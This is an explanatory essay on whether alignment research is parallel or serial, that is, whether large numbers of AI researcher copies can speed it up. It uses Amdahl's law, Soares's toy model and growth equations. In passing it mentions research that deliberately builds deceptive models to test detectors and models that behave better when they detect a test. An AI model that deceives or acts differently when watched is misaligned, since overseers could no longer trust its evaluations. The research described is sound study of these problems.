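# Parallel and serial work in alignment research

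## What it means for research to be parallel or serial

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, researchers compare training methods to see which makes a model less likely to flatter its users, or deliberately build a deceptive model to test whether a detector catches it. Some of it is closer to philosophy or mathematics, such as work on what it would mean for a system far more capable than its overseers to be aligned, and what anyone could measure today that bears on that question. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls these empirical and conceptual research, and distinguishes both from the engineering work of making a particular system better behaved, for instance by auditing its training data.

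Many people in the field expect AI systems to do a large share of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a critical paper from the AI Security Institute, call this "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. One reason, which Carlsmith gives in *AI for AI safety*, is that AI labor will probably speed up the building of more capable systems, and safety work will fall behind if it cannot use the same labor. Another is a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic has more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. In response, they built an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human direction. They write that scaling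 up AARs is much cheaper than hiring, and that in principle thousands of them working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours.

Whether thousands of agents can turn months into hours depends on which pieces of the research have to wait for which others.

### A ten-day project

Work is parallel when different workers can do parts of it at the same time, and serial when each step needs the result of the step before it. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay on which alignment problems to give to AI agents, applies the distinction to whole research directions. A direction is more parallel if people can start new projects in it without needing much from the existing ones. It is more serial if progress depends on one central problem that nobody can break into parts, perhaps because nobody understands it well enough yet.

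Most projects mix the two. A dependency graph shows how, with an arrow from each task to any task that cannot start until it is done. Suppose a team wants to know how often a new model deceives its users. Somebody first spends five days deciding what counts as deception and how to measure it. Ten evaluations follow, each in a different setting and each taking one worker two days. The evaluations can run in parallel because none needs another's result, but none can start until the first task is done. At the end, one person spends three days interpreting the combined results.

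choice of measure (5 days) → ten evaluations (2 days each) → synthesis (3 days)

| Workers | Choice | Ten evaluations | Synthesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 20 days | 3 days | 28 days |
| 5 | 5 days | 4 days | 3 days | 12 days |
| 10 | 5 days | 2 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 2 days | 3 days | 10 days |

Ten workers finish the project almost three times as fast as one, but a thousand finish no faster than ten because 990 of them have nothing to do. The remaining ten days are the project's serial depth, the duration of its longest chain of dependent steps, which extra workers cannot shorten. Here the chain runs from the choice through any one of the evaluations to the synthesis.

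The 990 can still be useful if there is more to evaluate. A thousand evaluations would take one person 2,008 days, but a thousand people could still do them in ten. So a big team can evaluate more things even when it can't finish sooner. The value of the extra evaluations depends on whether they reveal anything that the first fifty did not. They also don't prevent false starts. If the team discovers during the synthesis that it measured the wrong thing, it has to start again and take another ten days, however many people it has.

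A large enough team could avoid some of the wait by trying many options at once. It could guess twenty plausible measures of deception, run the ten evaluations under each of them while somebody is still choosing the measure, and then throw away the results for the other nineteen. If the right measure was among the twenty, two hundred workers could finish the project in eight days instead of ten. They could not finish sooner this way, because the choice still takes five days and the synthesis three. The resources needed for guessing also grow quickly as the possibilities multiply. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers the extreme case in which AI researchers run every possible experiment simultaneously and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion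 possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, also gives the everyday example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. With a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many improvements at once. Serial depth therefore depends on the tools that people have. Adding workers doesn't reduce it, but a new tool may, although somebody has to invent the tool first.

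### Short, checkable and well-specified tasks

Parallel work often consists of small, tidy tasks with clear answers, but those properties are separate from being parallel.

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* distinguishes parallelism, which concerns the dependencies between tasks, from length, which is how long each task takes. The essay's example is building training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices a task and receives a score. A hundred people can build a hundred environments at the same time, but each environment may still take weeks. Length matters for AI labor in particular because agents tend to manage short tasks before long ones. If an agent can only be trusted with a day's work, it can't take on a whole environment, even though the environments can be built in parallel, until somebody finds a way to split each one into smaller jobs.

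Research can be serial even when each experiment is short. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Each experiment takes twenty minutes, and its result decides what the next one should be. A hundred experiments in sequence take more than 33 hours, and a second researcher could do nothing in that time except follow a different hunch.

Research can also be easy to check and still be serial. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AARs tried to train bad behavior out of a model. Checking was easy because a separate evaluator scored every attempt automatically. But each AAR worked serially for up to 48 hours. It read the leaderboard, proposed a method, trained the model, got its score, and then started over with that score to consider. The five AARs worked in parallel with each other and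 communicated to some extent through a shared forum. A sixth might well find a better method without making any other AAR's next step come sooner.

Plentiful output can be very hard to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes automated research at Arcadia Impact, where a single run produced a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) full of dense jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Checking can use up the time that parallel work saves. If one reviewer in the deception project needs half a day for each evaluation, ten evaluations add five days, and a thousand add 500. A second competent reviewer would halve that time because the evaluations are only waiting in a queue, whereas adding a person does not speed up a step that depends on an unfinished result.

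How well a task is specified doesn't determine whether it is parallel or serial. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone can write down the rule they used. A similar task in alignment would be sorting ten thousand conversations by whether the model was subtly condescending. No one could define the category exactly, but people would mostly agree on the cases, and the work is fully parallel because ten thousand workers could take one conversation each. Proving that some training method has a certain guarantee is a crisp task, since the theorem's statement specifies it completely and a computer can check the proof. But the work may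 be serial, because the proof may go through a dozen lemmas, each of which makes sense only once the one before it is in place.

Wen and colleagues call a task "outcome-gradable" if its result can be scored automatically against a fixed measure, and they say most current alignment research does not meet this definition. The term refers only to scoring, so an outcome-gradable task may take few or many successive attempts.

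### More copies, faster copies, longer hours

An operator can duplicate an AI researcher, unlike a human one, and run the copies at the same time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an account of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, describes starting with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and all nine had a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code and a server that scored their ideas. Copies with the same prompt may well have the same ideas, so Anthropic gave each a slightly different one.

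A workforce of fixed ability consists of AI researchers whose underlying model isn't improved, though operators may run more of them and run them for longer. Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual plan roughly as one in which developers release a series of agents, each with fixed capabilities, and many instances of one agent work with human researchers on how to align the next. The work can progress even while ability stays fixed, because results, code and tools accumulate.

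Developers might also deliberately keep ability fixed for longer than the normal gap between models. During such a capability hold, they do not build or use models stronger than a set level. Plan A, the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, includes a version of this hold as humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, describes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the strategy also calls for vast numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts to do alignment research.

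In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause but proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a significantly stronger new model may not be used to help make future models more capable (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is ample time for a ten-day project but not much for a chain of thought that takes years.

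How long such a chain takes depends on the workers' speed and hours, and *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* separates these from the number of workers in a calculation. The inputs are guesses, and the author acknowledges more or less making up the central one. In its scenario, a cautious group of developers stops improving its AI and turns all its computers over to alignment research. The computers that trained the model, a quarter of the world's AI chips in early 2023, can produce about 20 million tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's time and come from ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. One stream produces about 50 tokens a second, so it finishes its ten in a fifth of a second, and the AI researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day rather than eight, which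 triples the gain. Each AI researcher therefore does fifteen months of work in one calendar month.

The essay estimates that there are 15,000 of these researchers. (Its inputs seem to allow about 40,000, since each one uses 500 of the 20 million tokens, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison here.) It then describes a model trained with a thousand times the computing power, in four months instead of twelve. This gives 1.5 million researchers, a hundred times as many, but each still does fifteen months of work in a month. A line of reasoning that would take one person two years therefore takes about seven weeks with either workforce.

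Running copies faster shortens a chain of dependent thought, but adding more copies does not. Working longer hours also shortens it in calendar time, but only until an eight-hour day has become a 24-hour day.

Faster thinking does not shorten steps that consist of waiting for a machine. Training runs and experiments also have serial depth, as Trammell points out, because many of their computations need the output of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but finishing any single experiment sooner takes something like faster chips. Suppose the two-day evaluations in the deception project are all machine time, while the choice and the synthesis are all thought. Researchers with the essay's fifteenfold advantage would finish eight days of thinking in about half a day, but the evaluations would still take two days. The project would take about two and a half days instead of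 ten, most of it spent waiting. The same limit applies to the hope of compressing months into hours. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, each training run took up to two hours, on deliberately small models, so ten runs that each depended on the one before could take most of a day no matter how many AARs were available. Human supervision can also cause delays, because if the method needs a person's judgment before the next step, the work has to wait for that person.

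In the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. If developers got that time, held their models at the present level and ran a hundred thousand copies of them on alignment, which work would go faster, and which would take about as long as it would with nine copies?

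## The argument that alignment lacks serial time, not labor

According to an argument from the early days of the field, the most important alignment work has to be done in sequence, so a hundred thousand copies would take about as long as nine. The argument began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which considered whether slow world economic growth might be a good thing. FAI is Friendly AI, his term for AI that keeps goals good for humanity even as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had grown up believing in economic growth, and he still thought it was good in any future of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI and AI whose builders had not solved that problem. If Friendly AI lost, he thought the most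 likely reason would be that it needed too much "serial research depth". Its researchers would have to work out a theory of how an AI can rewrite itself without losing its goals, and each insight would depend on earlier ones. People building unsafe AI could combine many separate pieces of work and make up for poor understanding with computing power, so they would gain more from a richer world with more researchers and chips. He wrote that he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035.

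A commenter called mwengler objected that a slower economy would slow work on both safe and unsafe AI, so whichever would have come first still would, only later. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, made up some figures for the same discussion that illustrate the objection. Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does ten units of unsafe work and one of safe work. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, safety researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units by then, so growth would make no difference if only the amount of work mattered.

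Wei Dai preferred the 100 years because something might happen in the meantime to change the ratio. Serial depth is a different reason to prefer them. If the safe design depends on a chain of ideas that takes 50 years to work through, people have time for it in the slow world but not in the fast one, even though they do the same total amount of work in both.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Katja Grace, who later led the research project AI Impacts, granted the rest of the argument but replied that growth should have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do work in sequence that several would otherwise have split, and the field loses less time to newcomers who start out ignorant. Her examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which both leave researchers more time for research. Yudkowsky answered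 that he expected Paul Christiano, another participant, to disagree. Christiano then wrote that Grace's point seemed right and that Yudkowsky had the direction of the effect wrong.

The effect is probably small for human researchers. Someone who thinks hard for thirty hours a week might manage forty with no driving or housework, but growth doesn't make anybody think faster. The effect matters more for AIs that do research, because their operators can buy faster thinking as well as more AIs.

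Christiano, who later co-invented the training of AI from human feedback, also had a broader complaint. He broke the argument into five claims:

1. Future welfare depends above all on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. They will do so quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether they have a theory of how an AI's goals stay stable.
4. Compared with building unsafe AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
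5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the work on AI is.

He didn't see how anyone could give any of these more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Even if they were all true, he expected the harm from growth to be tiny compared with its other effects, such as a lower risk of war.

Yudkowsky replied that anything, even the moon landing, looks improbable once somebody breaks it into enough steps. He gave odds of between 5:1 and 10:1 in favor of the first claim and thought the second irrelevant, since even 80 years would not have made him relax. He treated the third and fourth as one claim, at between 2:1 and 4:1, and gave the fifth 10:1 or better. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly one half to two thirds. Two people who had thought about the same argument at length therefore differed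 by a factor of at least fifty. Reasoning from first principles would not close that gap, because neither of them had measurements of anything in the list.

Few people would now call the second claim on the list a long shot. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes *The Hinton Lectures* of 2026, in which Christiano argues that capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. The claim about economic activity doesn't matter for deciding what to do with a workforce of AI researchers. That decision depends on whether safety requires a theory at all and whether serial depth is what makes the theory hard to get, both of which are disputed.

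In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt (posting as owencb) questioned how much of the work has to be serial. He argued that science already has institutions, such as peer review, that make naturally serial work more parallel, and he thought they had let mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Peer review does let many people work out a theorem's consequences at once, and it lets one person continue where another stopped. It saves them the time of checking the proof themselves, but passing work between people doesn't shorten the sequence of steps, and someone still has to prove the theorem before others can build on it.

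Another commenter, jimrandomh, was more confident that progress in computer chips was serially limited than that safety research was. The chip industry had plenty of money and had probably already gained what it could from parallel work, while safety research had so little money that nobody had found out how much it would gain. This reply is still reasonable wherever a laboratory has more promising directions than people to pursue them, as Wen and colleagues say Anthropic does. More people could work on those directions, even if other research may need more time.

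### A thousand person-years

Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, gave a numerical version of the argument in 2022. He was answering researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that their work advances alignment even more. Soares thought that two units of alignment progress for one of capability was usually not a good trade, because the researchers were gaining parallel work but losing time for serial work.

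In Soares's toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. With perfect efficiency, 180 people would finish them in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years divide into four 25-year pieces, and nobody can finish any of these sooner.

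The four long parts can run in parallel, so the project's serial depth is 25 years. The table shows how long the project takes with perfect efficiency, first from scratch and then with all 900 years of parallel work already done.

| People | From scratch | With the 900 person-years already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 years | 25 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 25 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 100,000 | 25 years | 25 years |

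Suppose AGI is 26 years away and 40 people start today. They finish with a year to spare. Now suppose the 900 person-years are already done, but AGI comes two years earlier, after 24 years. The four long parts still take 25 years each, so each is a year short when AGI arrives, even though the field has done 996 of the 1,000 person-years. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence".

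The same table shows when the trade would help. If AGI is 30 years away and the field has only 20 people, they need 50 years and will fail. With the trade, they have 28 years to do 25 years of work, and they succeed. So the toy model doesn't establish that time is scarcer than labor. That is true if the field has at least 40 efficient workers, but labor is scarcer if it has far fewer. Soares's conclusion also depends on alignment already being short of time rather than labor, which he asserts from his knowledge of the field.

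The result also depends on the deadline. Losing two years turns success into failure only if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was coming in ten years, the field was going to fail anyway, and if it was coming in 40, the field would still have enough time to succeed. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next fifty years, losing two years lowers the chance of success by four percentage points. That is a large loss, but a large enough benefit could justify it.

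Soares says the model simplifies his real picture, which is more complicated. Since he chose all the numbers, the model can show at most that a trade which looks generous in person-years can still be fatal. It can't show how long the longest chain in alignment is, or that any particular piece of research lies on it.

The 25 years are years of human thought, so AI researchers who think faster could shorten them. At the fifteenfold speed guessed at earlier, a 25-year chain of work would take 20 months, and a five-year piece would take four months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for might then be about enough. This assumes that AI researchers can do the serial work at all, and that none of it consists of waiting for experiments.

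### Which alignment work is serial

Outside the toy model, Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and more serial the more it needs a good conceptual framework. His clearest case of parallel work is "AI psychologizing", in which a very large group of people with good tools for looking inside an AI figure out what it is thinking. His clearest case of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization. He puts much current research between the two.

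Soares gives two reasons for thinking that frameworks take time. Some seem to need one person who thinks about little else for years, as Einstein did before general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did when he rebuilt algebraic geometry. Others seem to need a new generation of researchers. A field is built around subtly wrong concepts, and students grow up with them. Eventually a few students know the technical material well enough to see the problem and are young enough to find a new approach. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis and quantum physics, among other fields. If alignment needs three such rounds, a huge field with five years left won't complete them.

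One reader objected that all the examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial work people do. The reader added that engineering is much more parallel and that technology advances faster in wartime. Another replied that the examples are theoretical because nobody knows, even in principle, how to align a very capable AI, and a field has to get past that stage before it can divide the job among thousands of engineers.

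The reply is strong for superintelligence, where nobody can list the tasks. It is weaker for existing models, which developers keep making better behaved without a general theory of minds. Mathematics is also no longer a safe example of work that has to be slow, since Wiblin says AI has already automated it. But Soares's argument is mostly about inventing the concepts for a new field, which is different from proving a stated theorem.

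A reader called 307th doubted that alignment has a long chain of serial work of its own. 307th argued that researchers can't align a system without knowing its architecture and how it learns, and that they find this out by building AI. 307th compared this to nuclear fusion, where nobody can do much safety research without also learning how to make a reactor work. On this view, the years before the relevant kind of AI exists contribute little to alignment, and slowing AI down early would mostly extend the time theorists spend guessing.

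Soares considers a similar view in an imagined dialogue with a conscientious AI developer, who says that the best minds will turn to alignment once there is a misaligned AI to study. He grants for the sake of argument that the field would then have many more researcher-years. But he thinks it would still have few calendar years, because several groups would make the key discoveries at about the same time and nobody would keep them secret for long. A capability hold would add calendar time then, when it would be most useful if 307th is right.

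### Why researchers may not "stack"

Soares also doubts that strong researchers speed one another up. Researchers "stack", in his word, if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In alignment, he saw each capable newcomer start something different. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs did not help each other, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either one. Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy each took another direction. Soares guessed that assistants and administrative help might make one of these people twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and they had failed. In a second toy model, which he calls "crappy", every leader's approach succeeds after 30 years, so a thousand leaders finish no sooner than the first would have alone.

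Several readers pointed out that real approaches would not all take exactly 30 years. If the times vary at random, the quickest of many attempts will finish sooner than a typical one. Under one convenient assumption, ten independent attempts that average 30 years produce their first success in three years. But that assumption also allows success on the first day, and implies that a thousand attempts would produce their first success within eleven days. Another reader noted that Soares's point still holds if every attempt needs some minimum amount of time.

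More people also help if most approaches are dead ends, because someone is then more likely to be pursuing one that works. After 30 years, a field with fifty approaches might succeed where a field with five would fail. People who join later may also need less time, since they can read about what went wrong with earlier approaches.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure to stack comes from the problem and how much from the people. One commenter argued that researchers have to build on existing work to publish in academic journals, while the alignment forums reward them for inventing their own formalism. Another said that good researchers should expect to fail many times at coordinating teams, because management is a separate skill. Soares was also describing a handful of people who had joined the field when it barely existed, many of them probably to work on an idea of their own.

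Copies of an AI will generally work on whatever their operator assigns, so it should be easier to combine their efforts on one line of research than those of human researchers. But if left to choose their own work, a thousand copies might explore fewer directions than Soares's five researchers did.

### Trying to make theory parallel

People who accept the argument have looked for ways around it. When a reader asked in 2013 how Friendly AI research could become more parallel, Yudkowsky imagined a competent government running a secret project with thousands of researchers. Secrecy mattered because safety researchers who share their ideas freely may help the people building unsafe AI. He thought such a project could use more people without leaking, but it might not remove the need to do much of the work in sequence, and he usually considered it politically impossible.

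A later discussion on the forum LessWrong started from Soares's view and focused on how researchers could parallelize "inherently" serial theory. Brendan Long suggested speeding up the individual theorist, as an engineer might speed up a single processor. Other people could cook and mow the lawn, and experts could answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. Like Grace's coffee lids, these measures shorten each step without reducing the number of steps. An AI assistant that has read the whole literature could provide much of this help.

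Nathan Helm-Burger proposed funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, expecting perhaps 1% of them to succeed. The person who had asked the question liked the idea but didn't think it quite answered the question, because each team's work would be as serial as before.

Helm-Burger also suggested that researchers had not stacked because compatible pairs are rare. From experience in academia, Helm-Burger put the chance that two competent researchers see a new problem the same way, and get along well enough to make each other more productive, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten researchers form 45 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one is good is between about 4% and 20%. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about 5 to 25 good ones. The odds are only an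 impression, but if they are roughly right, Soares may have seen little stacking because the field was small.

### Knowing the path in advance

Soares advises guarding serial time and worrying less about parallel labor. To follow this advice, people have to know which work is serial. A commenter who liked the distinction pointed out that they may not know, and may have to find out through parallel research. For example, a theorist might set aside ten years to develop a theory of how an AI's goals shift during training. A few hundred experiments run in the same month could reveal a simple pattern that makes most of the theory unnecessary, or a confusion nobody had noticed that adds another ten years.

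The longest chain has already changed once. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought the most likely obstacle was the theory of stable self-improvement. Developers have since built very capable systems by training large neural networks, and that theory plays little part in most of their alignment research. It may still prove essential, but anyone who set priorities by the 2013 list would have spent the years since on a problem that has so far mattered less than expected.

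Vaniver, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suspected that researchers see their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as more parallel. He suggested a test in which researchers ask whether they would rather have two of themselves for six months and then nobody for six months, or one of themselves for a year. They then ask which would be best for somebody in a different field, and if the answer changes, they look for a real difference between the fields that explains it. For human researchers this is only a thought experiment, but an operator could run it with AI researchers by giving two copies six months and one copy a year on the same problem and comparing what they produce.

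Finally, alignment may not need a full theory. One reader found Soares convincing only if success requires one. The alternative is a craft, meaning methods that work on current and somewhat stronger systems even though nobody can fully explain why. Researchers would use AI systems aligned this way to develop methods for the next generation before anyone built it. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". It still has serial steps, one for each generation, but none is a 25-year wait for a new framework. It works only if the craft stays ahead of capability, so progress must be gradual or developers must agree to hold back.

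Carlsmith proposes something similar in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and would use a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. In Soares's terms, labor would then speed up the serial work. But choosing what to measure may depend on the missing concepts.

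## Mathematical models of what extra researchers add

Soares invented his example of 25-year pieces of work to show that a field can run out of time even when it has plenty of people. Computer engineers and economists have formulas for how much each extra worker adds, given how much of the work is serial or how much the workers' efforts overlap. Nobody knows these quantities for alignment research, but the formulas still show which ones matter, and why people who agree about what nine copies would achieve can disagree completely about what a hundred thousand would.

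### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a program that runs on many processors at once. A share s of the program's running time has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides evenly among N processors. If the program takes one hour on a single processor, then on N processors it takes s hours for the serial part and (1 − s)/N hours for everything else. So:

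speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The same arithmetic works for researchers. Suppose a tenth of a project is serial and the rest can be split evenly. Nine copies of a researcher need 0.1 of the original time for the serial part and another 0.1 for the rest, so they finish five times as fast as one copy. A hundred copies need 0.109 of the original time and finish 9.2 times as fast. A thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can reach ten times, because the serial part still takes a tenth of the original time. Going from one copy to nine saves 80% of the original time, while going from a hundred to a hundred thousand saves less than 1%.

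Even a tiny serial share of the work greatly reduces the speedup from a large team. In a 2019 Taylor & Francis textbook, Vivek Kale gives the example of a program that is 99% parallel and runs only about 50 times faster on 100 machines than on one.

Amdahl's law can overestimate the speedup from extra researchers because it assumes the parallel part of a project can be divided without limit. In the ten-day deception project, 8 of the 28 person-days were serial, so the formula gives a maximum speedup of 3.5 times. The real maximum was 2.8 times, because nobody could split a two-day evaluation. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out what a bigger team gains by taking on more evaluations.

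The formula can also allow for faster thinking, which shortens serial thought but not the wait for an experiment. Split the serial share into thought, t, and waiting, w. Suppose the rest of the project is all thought, and each copy thinks f times as fast as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (w + t/f + (1 − w − t)/(f × N))

With 100 copies, a serial share of a tenth, and the fifteenfold speed guessed at earlier, the project goes about 138 times as fast if the serial part is all thought. This is 15 times the earlier speed-up of 9.2. If half of the serial part is waiting, the speed-up is only 18.5. More copies or faster ones would then not help much, because running the experiment takes a twentieth of the original time, which limits the speed-up to 20. The team would gain more from a way to run the experiment on a smaller model.

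### Duplication

Amdahl's law has no place for two researchers who spend the same month finding the same thing. Economists allow for this with an exponent. The usual equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 growth model, is:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology they have reached so far, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication and coordination problems, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) accounts for "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

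*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, following earlier work on the whole economy by Bloom and colleagues. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the rate of progress by 68%, and multiplying their number by 100 multiplies the rate by 100^0.75, or about 32. With a λ of 0.4, at the low end of proposed values, the same 100-fold increase multiplies the rate by a bit more than 6.

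| Copies | Amdahl's law, 10% serial | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 178 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 5,623 | 100 |

Amdahl's law and the 3/4 exponent predict almost the same speedup for nine copies, so it would be hard to tell them apart with an experiment of that size. For a hundred thousand copies, their predictions differ by a factor of more than 500. Going from nine copies to a hundred thousand doubles the speed under Amdahl's law and multiplies it by about 1,100 under the 3/4 exponent. An extrapolation from a small team to a huge one therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula.

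Some estimates for AI research put the exponent above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average another study's results over three subfields of AI and get a λ of 1.40. A hundred times as many researchers would then make progress more than 600 times as fast, as if duplication were negligible and each newcomer made everybody else more productive. It's more likely that the estimate includes progress that had other causes. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the field, so the estimate may credit researchers with progress that came from better access to computing. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt such figures. The underlying study also measures the number of researchers by counting those who published papers in a subfield, which could bias the result in either direction.

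It is unclear how far an exponent estimated for human researchers applies to copies of an AI system. A growing field has to hire less and less suitable candidates, while the thousandth copy is as good as the first. Copies also don't need years of training before they can read each other's work. But they all have the same education, so they lack the variety of backgrounds that a thousand people would have.

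The second exponent matters for a capability hold because progress slows if the number and ability of the researchers stay fixed while ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this point to AI labor, arguing that a fixed population of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole. At that value, a hundredfold increase in researchers initially makes technology grow 32 times as fast, but the growth rate returns to its original level once technology has improved about fourfold. A hold might similarly produce many results in the first months and then a long period of slow progress, although nobody knows how quickly alignment ideas get harder to find.

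### A ceiling on useful labor

The growth equation allows any rate of progress if L is large enough. With an exponent of 3/4 and 100 million times as many researchers, a ten-year project takes about five minutes. Trammell thinks this is a flaw in the standard models, which allow for diminishing returns but set no limit on how much labor can be useful at one time.

Trammell's remedy is to set effective labor to the smaller of the labor available and the labor that existing coordination tools can put to use. These tools, which he calls parallelization technology, include shared logs, forums, and methods of dividing up tasks and merging the results. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If the tools can handle 1,000 copies and λ is 3/4, progress is 178 times as fast as with a single copy, whether the operator runs 1,000 copies or 100,000. Tools that could handle 2,000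 copies would raise this to about 300 times, provided the operator ran at least that many.

Trammell attributes the ceiling to two bottlenecks, the serial depth of experiments and the need to coordinate thinking. A million AI researchers are only useful if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and context and can share code and experiment logs directly. Replacing people with AI might therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Raising it further would take more research, which is subject to the same constraints.

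What happens next depends on how fast the tools improve. Trammell was writing about AI that speeds up its own development, and he distinguishes three cases:

1. The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of effective researchers grows. The ceiling never matters, and the standard forecasts hold.
2. The tools improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on. Progress still accelerates explosively, only later.
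3. The tools improve just fast enough to keep ordinary exponential growth going. Automation may raise the growth rate, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

He thinks tools have usually kept up in the past, so a shortage of researchers mattered more. The past may be a poor guide. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Economists have checked their growth equations against inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work and accept that the equations may fail for extremely large amounts of labor, since people have to solve some problems in sequence.

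During a capability hold, the feedback loop in which better models add more researchers mostly stops, so the three cases reduce to whether the tools can support every copy the developers can afford to run. If they can, more copies help; otherwise, the copies should probably work on the tools first.

Ord finds a similar limit in what he calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around a loop in which one AI system helps to build the next. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 meters away, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, however powerful the amplifier is, because the sound has to cross the room before each step. Similarly, more researchers may get more out of each round of AI development, but they can't fit in extra rounds unless the rounds get shorter. The same limit applies to alignment work done in rounds. If every round needs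 at least two weeks of training and testing, a 90-day waiting period has room for at most six rounds, whether there are nine copies working or a hundred thousand.

### Searching for the best idea

A large team can make many attempts at the same step and keep the best one. The gain depends on how much the attempts vary in quality, and especially on how common extremely good ones are.

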